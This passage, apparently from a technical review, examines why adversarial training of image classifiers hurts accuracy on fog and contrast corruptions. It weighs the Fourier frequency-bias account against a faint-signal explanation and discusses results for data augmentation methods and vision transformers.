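Training on fog noise made the network much worse on fog, even though its heat map showed that it had become less sensitive to low-frequency noise, as intended. At severity 5, its accuracy was about the same as the adversarially trained network's 44.2%, even though that network had become more sensitive to low-frequency noise.

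Yin and colleagues replied that high and low frequencies are not interchangeable. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail with fairly little loss, but ignoring coarse structure would discard most of the picture. They cited the filtered ImageNet experiments, where accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones.

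This asymmetry is real, and it explains why training on low-frequency noise hurts performance. It doesn't explain why the network improved on low-frequency stripes but got worse on fog, even though both disturb the same frequencies. The NeurIPS reviewer had a more basic doubt and questioned whether fog noise is a good model of fog.

The benchmark's fog formula supports that doubt because it also fades the picture, leaving at most 40% of its contrast at severity 5 on CIFAR-10. Fog noise has the same average spectrum as the change fog makes, but it adds random patches to a picture that keeps its full contrast. A network trained on fog noise never sees a faded picture, and may well learn to treat faint coarse patterns as noise. On this reading, it matters whether a corruption adds a new pattern or weakens the existing one, and the spectrum doesn't show which.

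### Changing the frequency bias directly

A network trained on adversarial examples differs from an ordinary one in many ways besides its frequency preferences. Two later papers describe attempts to change only those preferences by adding a term to the training loss. Both attempts use the input gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the loss. The gradient's Fourier transform shows which frequencies the network is sensitive to.

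Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, summarised that transform in a single number. In one dimension, if $M_1$ to $M_l$ are the strengths of the gradient's frequencies from lowest to highest, the number is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{low}} = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall evenly from 1 to −1. A gradient with mostly coarse structure scores high. Training then minimises the ordinary loss minus $\lambda \log \mathcal{B}_{\text{low}}$, so a positive λ pushes the network towards low frequencies and a negative λ pushes it towards high ones. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and a budget of 8/255.

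| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary, pushed towards low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 |
| Single-step adversarial, pushed towards high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 |
| Single-step adversarial, pushed towards low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 79.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 |

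Pushing the adversarially trained network towards high frequencies raised its accuracy by 4 points on fog and 7 on contrast, while its clean accuracy fell slightly. The Fourier account predicts this, but results varied by three to four points either way, so the fog gain is uncertain. The gains also closed only a small part of the gap, which was 23 points on fog and 31 on contrast. Pushing the ordinary network towards low frequencies barely changed its accuracy on fog and lowered it by less than two points on contrast.

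The two 2019 papers disagree about contrast. In these figures, multi-step adversarial training has an excess penalty of 16 points on fog and 20 on contrast, so the contrast penalty is not limited to one unusual pair of networks, but its size clearly depends on which networks are compared.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report a result that is harder for the Fourier explanation to account for in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They measured the share of the input gradient's energy in each frequency band and found that adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. This supplied the ImageNet evidence that Yin and colleagues lacked. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes, some with adversarial training (an L2 budget of 3) and some with a penalty on sensitivity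 to anything but low frequencies. The accuracies below are for severity 2.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 | 59.2 |
| Penalty favouring low frequencies | 83.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 84.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 58.4 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast, but by under 3 points on clean images. The drop on fog and contrast is therefore at least as severe on full-size photographs as on CIFAR-10, at this budget and with this small set of classes. But the network trained with a penalty favouring low frequencies improved on both corruptions. It also gained 12 points on defocus blur, as expected of a low-frequency network, while adversarial training brought no improvement on that corruption.

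A preference for low frequencies is evidently not enough to cause the penalty. However, "low" in this experiment covers everything up to about 37 cycles across a 224-pixel image, and fog does most of its damage at the coarsest few cycles. A network could prefer the broad low range without being especially sensitive to those few cycles. The account could therefore still plausibly hold, but only as a claim about the very lowest frequencies, which is much narrower than a general shift from fine detail to coarse structure.

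### The spectra of the attacks

Adversarial training also changes which attacks work against a network. Yin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on every test image, kept the successful attacks, and averaged the spectra of their pixel changes. Against the ordinary network, the changes were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they had more high-frequency content than natural images do. Against the adversarially trained network, the changes were mostly low-frequency, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

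This result is evidence against the once popular idea that adversarial examples are a high-frequency problem. Several failed defences used JPEG compression to remove fine detail and the attack with it. Yin and colleagues point out that the ordinary network is sensitive at nearly all frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine detail will find errors at other frequencies.

The NeurIPS reviewer noted that the spectra come from a single attack and might look different with another one. Krishnamachari and colleagues give a reason to expect some similarity across attacks. Projected gradient descent and similar attacks follow the input gradient, so they concentrate their energy at the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. They confirmed this on networks they had deliberately made sensitive to middle frequencies, where the attacks were also mostly middle-frequency. The attack spectrum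 therefore largely measures the same sensitivity as the heat maps and adds little independent support for the Fourier account.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) compared adversarial and natural images for convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a set of patches. It found that the images differ mainly at middle and high frequencies, even for adversarially trained models. This finding and the earlier one could both be true if they use different measures. Photographs have very little energy at high frequencies, so a small change there is large in relative terms, while most of the attack's absolute energy may still be at low frequencies.

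The attack spectra also complicate the Fourier explanation. The training adversary adapts to the network, so as fine detail becomes less useful to attack, training should expose the network to more and more low-frequency changes. Yet the network ends up worse on coarse noise and fog. One likely reason is that the changes used in training are kept small, while those caused by fog are many times larger.

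### What the account predicts for larger models

The Fourier explanation does not depend on network size. If adversarial training shifts every network towards low frequencies, a large transformer should show the same pattern as a small convolutional network in a matched comparison with a similar budget. Adversarial training should produce a positive excess penalty on fog and contrast and a negative one on noise. Across all corruptions, the change in accuracy should rise with the fraction of high-frequency energy.

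The gain on noise and the loss on fog should also go together, because the Fourier explanation attributes both to the same shift. If a larger model or a different training recipe removes the fog loss, the noise gain should shrink too. A large noise gain with no excess loss on fog or contrast, measured against a matched ordinary model, would be evidence against the explanation. Higher fog accuracy in a large robust model would not be evidence against it without that comparison.

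Heat maps can also be used to check the explanation. If an adversarially trained model does worse on fog than its normally trained counterpart, it should also have a smaller low-error area at the centre of its map, and a model that does no worse on fog should not. This check has limited value, because the network in the fog-noise experiment improved at the centre of its map and still lost 28 points on severe fog.

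The prediction about noise is firmer than the one about fog. Yin and colleagues write that the connection between frequency and robustness is strongest for high-frequency corruptions. If adversarial training no longer helped large models on noise, that would therefore weaken the Fourier explanation more than if it no longer hurt them on fog, because the fog penalty already depends on details of fog and contrast that their spectra don't capture.

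## Perturbation budget, architecture and rival explanations (2020 to 2026)

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 papers had a budget of 8/255, which was meant for resisting attacks rather than coping with fog or noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested smaller budgets in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*. Their ResNet-18 averaged 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with 8/255. A larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and at 8/255 this loss cancelled the whole gain on corrupted ones. Ford and colleagues had found a gain of almost five points at 8/255, a difference that Kireev and colleagues attribute to their own smaller network and different training settings.

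### Fog and contrast at small budgets

Kireev and colleagues list accuracy on each corruption for eight L2 budgets. Accuracy on both fog and contrast falls with every increase in the budget, so a better average doesn't mean that these two improved. The table shows six of the eight budgets, with accuracies in per cent. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.22, so the 0.2 column is the closest to the L-infinity budget of 1/255.

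| L2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

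Spread evenly over the image, a budget of 0.01 would change each colour value by only about a twentieth of a brightness level on a 256-level scale, yet accuracy fell by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast. A steady decline over eight separately trained networks is hard to attribute to chance, although either drop alone could be chance, given how much the ordinary networks of 2019 differed on contrast.

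Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the decline on fog and contrast. With a budget of 0.1, which gave the best average, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. Accuracy fell 9.5 points more on fog and 11.4 points more on contrast than it did on clean images. The 2019 papers found a gap of about the same size on fog at 8/255. A small budget avoids most of the loss on clean images but not on fog or contrast, where the table shows the highest accuracy with a budget of zero, meaning no adversarial training.

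The Fourier account links the gain in accuracy on noise to the loss on fog. Both grow with the perturbation budget up to about 0.1. Beyond that, accuracy on noise plateaus because it is already close to the network's accuracy on clean images, while accuracy on fog drops another 16 points by a budget of 0.5.

AdvProp, a method in the same comparison, trains on clean and adversarial images together and gives each kind its own normalisation layers. Kireev and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 77.0% and barely changed accuracy on fog, which went from 88.5% to 88.2%. Accuracy on contrast still fell from 76.4% to 68.6%, although clean accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. A gain of 30 points on noise with almost no loss on fog is evidence against the idea that a single shift in frequency preference causes both the gains on noise and the losses on fog. Accuracy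 also changed differently on fog and contrast, which the Fourier account treats alike.

Gains in average accuracy may not carry over to larger images either. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best L-infinity budget raised average accuracy across corruptions by 0.2 points, and the best L2 budget raised it by 0.9.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 on five sets of small medical images. They used MedMNIST-C, a medical counterpart of CIFAR-10-C whose corruptions include changes of contrast. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on the corrupted images in four of the five sets. On retinal scans, for example, it rose from 27.7% to 60.9%, while accuracy on clean scans fell from 82.9% to 72.6%. They don't report results for each corruption separately,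 so the averages could hide a loss on contrast, as the CIFAR-10-C averages do.

### Networks made robust to one kind of corruption

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) produced similar gains and losses without adversarial examples. They started from networks trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image. They specialised one network in noise and blur, and another in low-frequency corruptions such as contrast loss.

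For the noise and blur network, they penalised the total variation of the first layer's output. If F is one of the grids of numbers that this layer computes, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{TV}(F) = \sum_{i,j} |F_{i,j+1} - F_{i,j}| + |F_{i+1,j} - F_{i,j}|$$

which is large when neighbouring values differ a lot. Penalising it makes the first layer pass on less fine detail. On ImageNet-100, this reduced errors on noise and blur and increased them on brightness, contrast and fog. Clean error also rose, from 11.8% to 14.8%. As with Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter, suppressing fine detail was enough to produce the pattern, which favours the Fourier account.

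The other network, which Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned on images with altered contrast, is harder to reconcile with it. This network improved on fog, frost and brightness as well as contrast, with no increase in error on clean images. Yin and colleagues had found that training on fog-shaped noise, which is also low-frequency, made their network worse on fog. Contrast changes fade the picture and fog-shaped noise does not, so the different results suggest that exposure to faded pictures helps in fog.

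The benefit for fog was less clear on the full ImageNet dataset. Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of the two specialised ResNet-50 networks and compared them with an ordinary pair trained with the same basic augmentation. The specialised pair had a lower error score relative to AlexNet on contrast (35 compared with 46), but both pairs scored 53 on fog. One of the specialised networks was trained for noise and blur, so averaging may have cancelled the other's gain on fog. On real road scenes in fog, the specialised pair had a slightly lower error rate, 17.7% compared with 19.0%.

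The paper also gives ImageNet-C results, where higher scores are worse, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work. This network scores 118 on fog and 111 on contrast, compared with 66 and 71 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Of the 15 corruptions, fog, brightness and contrast scores increase most, in line with the Fourier account. But the Gaussian noise score also rises, from 80 to 91, so the network shows no raw gain on noise. It misclassifies 46.2% of clean images, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network, so much of the damage reflects a weaker network overall.

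Krishnamachari and colleagues' penalty favouring low frequencies allows a more direct test, because it made a network rely on coarse structure at least as much as adversarial training did. On CIFAR-10 images with all but the coarsest frequencies removed, the penalised network scored 78.3%, the adversarially trained one 67.5% and the ordinary one 18.6%. Yet in their ImageNet tests, only adversarial training sharply lowered accuracy on fog.

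The small fog gain that Krishnamachari and colleagues report for the penalised network should be treated with caution, because fog accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. A version that spread a network's sensitivity over all frequencies scored 59.7% on fog at one strength and 40.5% at twice that strength. Across the eight combinations of frequency preference and penalty strength they tried, the lowest fog accuracy was 39.6%, still far above the adversarially trained network's 13.7%, so none of these shifts in frequency preference caused a loss like that from adversarial training.

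### 6,466 adversarially trained architectures

Architecture also affects robustness, and most of the experiments so far compare only one or two designs. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for architecture search, the automatic selection of a network's design. They trained all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection is a convolution of one of two sizes, an averaging step, a direct link or nothing. All the networks received the same adversarial training, with seven attack steps and a budget of 8/255.

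Wu and colleagues then ranked the CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under attack and by their accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption at severity 5. They compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is +1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The coefficient is about +0.92 for fog, above +0.93 for every other corruption except contrast, and between −0.56 and −0.57 for contrast, depending on the attack. The networks that best resist attack therefore tend to rank high on every corruption except severe contrast loss, where they tend to rank low.

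In this benchmark, accuracy under attack has a rank correlation of 0.985 with clean accuracy, so the networks that rank high on fog are mostly more accurate in general. The fog figure therefore doesn't mean that resisting attacks helps in fog. The comparison also includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on fog or low contrast.

The benchmark does separate fog from contrast, and simple arithmetic shows how far. If A has a correlation of $r_{AB}$ with B and $r_{AC}$ with C, the correlation between B and C must satisfy

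$$r_{AB}\,r_{AC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)} \;\le\; r_{BC} \;\le\; r_{AB}\,r_{AC} + \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}$$

Accuracy under the multi-step attack with a budget of 8/255 has a correlation of 0.918 with fog accuracy and −0.574 with contrast accuracy. The correlation between fog and contrast accuracy must therefore lie between −0.85 and −0.20, so architectures that do better in severe fog tend to do worse under severe contrast loss. If a preference for coarse or fine structure were the main difference between these networks on low-frequency corruptions, fog and contrast accuracy should rise and fall together.

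Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack have a correlation of 0.985, so by the same formula the correlation between clean accuracy and contrast accuracy must lie between −0.71 and −0.42. Architectures that do better on clean images therefore also tend to do worse under severe contrast loss, and the benchmark can't be used to determine whether resistance to attack contributes to the negative figure.

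One possible reason is that the contrast corruption leaves an image's average colour unchanged. A weak network that classifies mostly by overall colour, such as blue for ships and green for frogs, would lose little accuracy when contrast drops. The benchmark contains many weak networks. Among those with four of the six connections removed, the most robust to attack reached only 53.2% accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation. They note that accuracy on fog and contrast is poor at severity 5, so the contrast ranking may rest on small differences between networks that all do badly.

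Their results cover only small convolutional networks. The Fourier account also concerns how training changes a given network, not how different designs compare. Even so, a corruption's position on the frequency scale evidently predicts poorly how architecture affects accuracy on it.

### Why contrast loss looks low-frequency

The contrast formula gives a reason to expect this separation. Because it multiplies every frequency except zero by the same factor c, the change it makes, −(1 − c)(x − m), has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph x without its mean colour m. In h(C), Yin and colleagues' fraction of high-frequency energy, the factor (1 − c)² appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

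$$h(C) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\|H(x-m)\|^2}{\|x-m\|^2}\right]$$

This leaves the high-frequency share of the photographs themselves. Contrast loss therefore scores as low-frequency only because photographs are mostly low-frequency, and it scores the same at every severity. Noise, however, overwhelms the weak fine detail long before it disturbs the strong coarse structure.

A preference for coarse structure should therefore help on noise, but it gives no clear reason for a loss on contrast, where coarse and fine structure fade equally. The benchmark also stores the faded image in whole brightness levels, and the rounding errors do the most harm to the weakest waves, which are usually the fine ones. If anything, this should favour a network that relies on coarse structure. These points count only against the explanation, since Yin and colleagues did find that their low-pass filter lowered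 accuracy on contrast by more than it lowered clean accuracy.

Fog fades the picture and adds a coarse pattern. These two effects can be partly separated on CIFAR-10-C, because some levels of fog fade the picture exactly as much as some levels of contrast loss. The penalties below come from Ford and colleagues' figures.

| Contrast left in the picture | Corruption | Raw penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
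| 50% | Contrast, severity 2 | 9.6 |
| 50% | Fog, severity 4 | 23.3 |
| 40% | Contrast, severity 3 | 11.6 |
| 40% | Fog, severity 5 | 32.4 |

About eight points of each penalty match the loss on clean images. Fading alone adds about two to four more points, while fog adds 15 to 24. Most of the fog penalty in this pair of networks must therefore come from the added pattern, or from the pattern and the fading together. The Fourier account fits this part of fog well because the pattern is coarse, but it fits contrast loss, where nothing is added, much less well.

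### Could an adversarially trained network ignore faint signals?

A rival explanation is based on the size of the signal rather than its frequency. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same prediction when pixel values change by up to ε. The network might also learn to ignore any pattern fainter than ε, even one that comes from a real object.

Suppose a dog's ear is 60 brightness levels darker than the image average. Contrast reduction with c = 0.05, the strongest setting on ImageNet-C, shrinks this difference to 3 levels. An adversary with a budget of 4/255 can change each pixel by 4 levels, so it could erase the ear or draw a faint one where there was none. Training against this adversary therefore discourages the network from relying on a 3-level ear.

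In general, a feature falls within the budget if it started less than ε/c from the mean. The table gives this limit in brightness levels out of 255, and the approximate excess penalty on contrast from Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures.

| Contrast severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on ImageNet-C, budget 4/255 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Limit on CIFAR-10-C, budget 8/255 | 11 | 16 | 20 | 27 | 53 |
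| Excess penalty on CIFAR-10-C (points) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 22 |

The penalty rises roughly in step with the limit, as the explanation predicts. This is weak evidence for it, because the penalty was measured on a single pair of networks and almost any explanation would predict larger losses on fainter images.

The explanation is only an argument, and it has a gap. If every pixel of a faded image is within ε of the mean colour, the whole image is within ε of a uniform picture of that colour. So are similarly faded images of other classes with the same mean colour. A network that gave one answer everywhere within ε of the uniform picture couldn't tell these images apart. But adversarial training only trains the network to give a constant answer around the training photographs, which have full contrast, so its behaviour near a uniform picture is extrapolation. Even around photographs, the training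 doesn't fully succeed. The most robust network in Wu and colleagues' benchmark kept the right answer under attack on only 48.2% of images at the full budget.

The L2 results of Kireev and colleagues are a more serious problem for the idea of a strict cut-off at ε, which can't explain why accuracy on contrast fell at budgets of both 0.1 and 0.01. In a CIFAR-10 image whose colour values typically differ from the mean by 0.2 (an illustrative figure), the whole picture apart from its mean has an L2 norm of about 11. The strongest contrast setting shrinks this to about 1.7, which is still 17 times the larger budget and more than 160 times the smaller one. The smaller budget could cover the evidence for the class only if that evidence made up less than 1% of the faded picture's norm.

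Results under mild contrast loss also support this. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 81.9% on brightness and 77.1% on contrast at severity 1, where the contrast factor is 0.75. Few additional features fall below the perturbation budget at that setting. The comparison doesn't include a normally trained network, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap between the two scores.

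These objections don't rule out a looser version of the explanation, in which adversarial training may make a network less responsive to small differences in general, without any sharp cut-off. Kireev and colleagues also tested gradient regularisation, which penalises this responsiveness without using an adversary. It lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 83.1% on fog, from 76.4% to 68.1% on contrast, and by 1.7 points on clean images. It also raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by about 20 points. So penalising responsiveness was enough to produce part of the pattern, since accuracy fell more on fog than on clean images, and most on contrast. But the penalty may also have changed which frequencies the network relies on, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from lower responsiveness.

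### Tests of excessive invariance and faint images

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) supports the premise that robust networks can ignore small but meaningful changes. It reports that networks trained to resist Lp-bounded attacks are more vulnerable than undefended ones to invariance-based examples, in which the image is altered enough to change its true label but the network's answer stays the same.

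Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reported the same trade-off in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images that altered the label people gave them, but leading robust networks kept their original answers. Some of these networks were mathematically guaranteed to keep their answer under changes of that size, which made the mistake unavoidable. A budget can therefore cover meaningful differences, but these changes were deliberate edits to particular images. Contrast loss weakens the whole image and leaves its label intact, so neither paper directly tests the faint-signal explanation.

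Randomized smoothing, a closer case, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote over the network's answers, which guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports performance drops of 35% to 75% for smoothed networks on low-frequency corruptions such as fog and frost. The faint-signal explanation fits this result, because the defence adds noise of the same strength to every image and so hides more of what is left when fog fades the picture. The Fourier account also predicts the drop, because the networks train on Gaussian noise. The paper proposes training on augmentations that cover a wide range of frequencies. This made the smoothed networks more resistant across the whole spectrum, so the weakness comes at least partly from the training data.

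*Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) found that suitable training can also make ordinary networks insensitive to contrast, even at extremely low levels, without side effects. It notes that earlier studies found accuracy falling at about 20% contrast. The information needed for classification therefore survives severe fading, so the contrast penalty must come at least partly from networks learning not to use that information.

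If signal size relative to the budget matters, images with stronger contrast should also be harder to attack. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compared networks trained on images with half, normal and double contrast, all with roughly equal clean accuracy. The higher-contrast images were mostly harder to attack, but with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR images, doubling the contrast sometimes made the network less robust. The experiments didn't use adversarial training, so they support the general idea but don't show that the signal-to-budget ratio causes adversarial training's penalty on fog and low contrast.

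A direct test of the two explanations would measure how much contrast an adversarially trained classifier and a matched ordinary one each need to recognise a pattern at each spatial frequency. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a way to estimate these thresholds in models that handle both text and images, borrowed from experiments on human vision. The same method could be applied to the classifiers. If adversarial training only shifted the network towards coarse structure, the network should still detect coarse patterns at low contrast. If the network ignores faint signals, it should need more contrast than its ordinary counterpart at every frequency, including the lowest.

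## How augmentation and transformers raised accuracy on fog and contrast (2019 to 2026)

The fog and contrast penalty is how much less accurate an adversarially trained model is than an ordinary one on those corruptions, so it can grow because the adversarially trained model gets worse or because the ordinary one gets better. Ordinary models have improved a lot on both corruptions since 2019. Yin and colleagues reported one early improvement in the paper that proposed the Fourier account, where they also trained networks with AutoAugment, a form of data augmentation (randomly altering training images while keeping their labels).

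AutoAugment applies a short sequence of operations, such as rotations or colour changes, to each training image. An automated search chooses the sequences and the probability and strength of each operation to maximise accuracy on clean images rather than corrupted ones. Yin and colleagues removed the contrast and brightness operations because both appear in the corruption benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise |
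|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 67.7 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 78.3 |
| Trained on all the other corruptions | 95.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 93.4 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 42.9 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 65.3 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment narrowed the accuracy gap between clean and contrast-corrupted images from 14 points to less than two. It also improved accuracy on noise, so a gain on noise doesn't have to come with a loss on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, accuracy rose on 11 of the 12 corruptions tested and fell on zoom blur. The Fourier heat map is consistent with these results. Of the three ImageNet networks that Yin and colleagues mapped, the one trained with AutoAugment had the largest low-error area around the lowest frequencies, while Gaussian augmentation shrank that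 area. They also note that AutoAugment made the network worse at some frequencies.

For the row on training with all the other corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained a separate network for each test corruption, using every available corruption except that one. The network tested on fog had therefore trained on contrast loss and brightening, yet it scored only 0.6 points higher on fog than the ordinary network. AutoAugment gained almost five points without using contrast loss or brightening. Training on similar corruptions evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement on fog, although the noise and blur in the training mix may have cancelled some of the benefit.

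### What AugMix and RandAugment do to an image

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, blend altered copies of a picture instead of applying one long series of operations, which can make the picture unrecognisable. AugMix makes three copies and puts each through one to three random operations. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,g_i(x)$$

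Here $g_i$ is the series of operations for copy i, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. The training loss also includes a consistency term,

$$L(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

where p is the network's prediction for the original image, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its predictions for two AugMix versions. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, so the term penalises the network for changing its answer.

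AugMix's blending and consistency term both reduce error. On CIFAR-10-C, a convolutional network had an average error of 26.9% after ordinary training and 17.0% with random operations alone. Adding the consistency term reduced the error to 14.7%, adding the blending instead reduced it to 13.1%, and adding both reduced it to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which had an average error of 27.2% on CIFAR-10-C across four architectures, compared with 29.0% for ordinary training and 12.5% for AugMix. On clean images, its error was 17.3%, compared with 5.1% for AugMix.

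*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) simplifies AutoAugment by replacing its search with two settings, the number of operations N and a shared strength M. For each image, it picks N operations at random from a list of 14, with equal probability, and applies them all at strength M. The list includes rotation, shearing, posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels), contrast and brightness.

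### Overlap with the contrast corruption

RandAugment's contrast operation is close to the benchmark's contrast corruption. The usual implementation blends the image with a uniform grey of its average brightness, while the benchmark blends it with its mean colour. In RandAugment, the factor c can also exceed 1, which strengthens the contrast. With N = 2, about one training image in seven gets at least one contrast change. A model trained this way has seen reduced contrast, so its score on the contrast corruption no longer measures how it copes with an unfamiliar change.

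Larger models may also be trained on stronger versions of these changes. Cubuk and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the best augmentation strength, M, rises with the size of the network and of the training set. M applies to every operation, so a recipe tuned for a large model will usually include stronger contrast changes than one tuned for a small model. Some of the contrast improvement that seems to come from scale could therefore come from augmentation.

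Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this overlap by removing the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, as well as Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. But the blending in AugMix can itself reduce contrast. When copies of a picture are shifted or rotated differently, light areas in one fall on dark areas in another and partly cancel. The blend can't have more contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values, than the weighted average of its parts.

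AugMix's blend also has the same form as the fog corruption. For an image whose brightest value is 1, the fog formula is $x' = m\,x + (1-m)\,p$ with $m = 1/(1+a)$, where p is the cloud pattern. AugMix uses altered copies of the image in place of p. This similarity probably matters less than the loss of contrast, because AugMix helps much more on contrast than on fog.

The table shows the ImageNet-C errors of several ResNet-50 networks relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. Stylised training adds artistically restyled images. All rows except the first come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment as well.

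| | Clean error (%) | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Hendrycks and Dietterich | 23.9 | 66 | 71 | 80 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary, Hendrycks and colleagues | 23.9 | 75 | 79 | 79 | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 64 | 70 | 69 | 72.7 |
| Stylised training | 27.2 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 67 | 58 | 65 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and stylised training | 25.2 | 63 | 52 | 61 | 64.9 |

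The two ordinary networks have the same architecture and clean error, but they differ by nine points on fog and eight on contrast. The fog gains in the table are about as large as that difference, at six to 12 points over the weaker network. AugMix is eight points better than the weaker network on fog but one point worse than the stronger one. Its gain on contrast is more reliable, at 13 points even over the stronger network. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also differed widely on contrast in 2019, so fog and contrast scores seem to depend on training details that barely affect clean accuracy.

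*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) measured the distance between augmentations and corruptions in a space of image features, and found that augmentations help most on the corruptions they resemble. Several recent augmentations did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. So removing an operation because it shares a name with a test corruption doesn't make the test fully independent, since the remaining operations can still resemble that corruption.

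Fog tests unfamiliar conditions better than contrast does, because neither AugMix nor RandAugment adds a cloud pattern. Fog still partly overlaps with augmentation, since contrast and brightness changes reproduce its fading and brightening.

AugMix also bears on the Fourier account, because it shows that a network can become less sensitive to fine detail without becoming more sensitive to coarse changes. In Hendrycks and colleagues' heat maps of CIFAR-10 networks, the ordinary network had error rates above 80% at high frequencies. AugMix greatly reduced the errors at middle and high frequencies, and the network stayed robust at low ones. Adversarial training had increased errors at the lowest frequencies, so that loss must come from something specific to adversarial training and Gaussian noise.

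### Transformer results by corruption

Transformers show a large improvement in corruption scores on fog and contrast. The supplement to *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* gives results for FAN-B-Hybrid, a network of 50 million parameters that combines convolutions with self-attention, which transformers use to exchange information between image patches. It classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its corruption error is lowest on contrast, at 34, compared with 37 on fog, 40 on Gaussian noise and 64 on glass blur.

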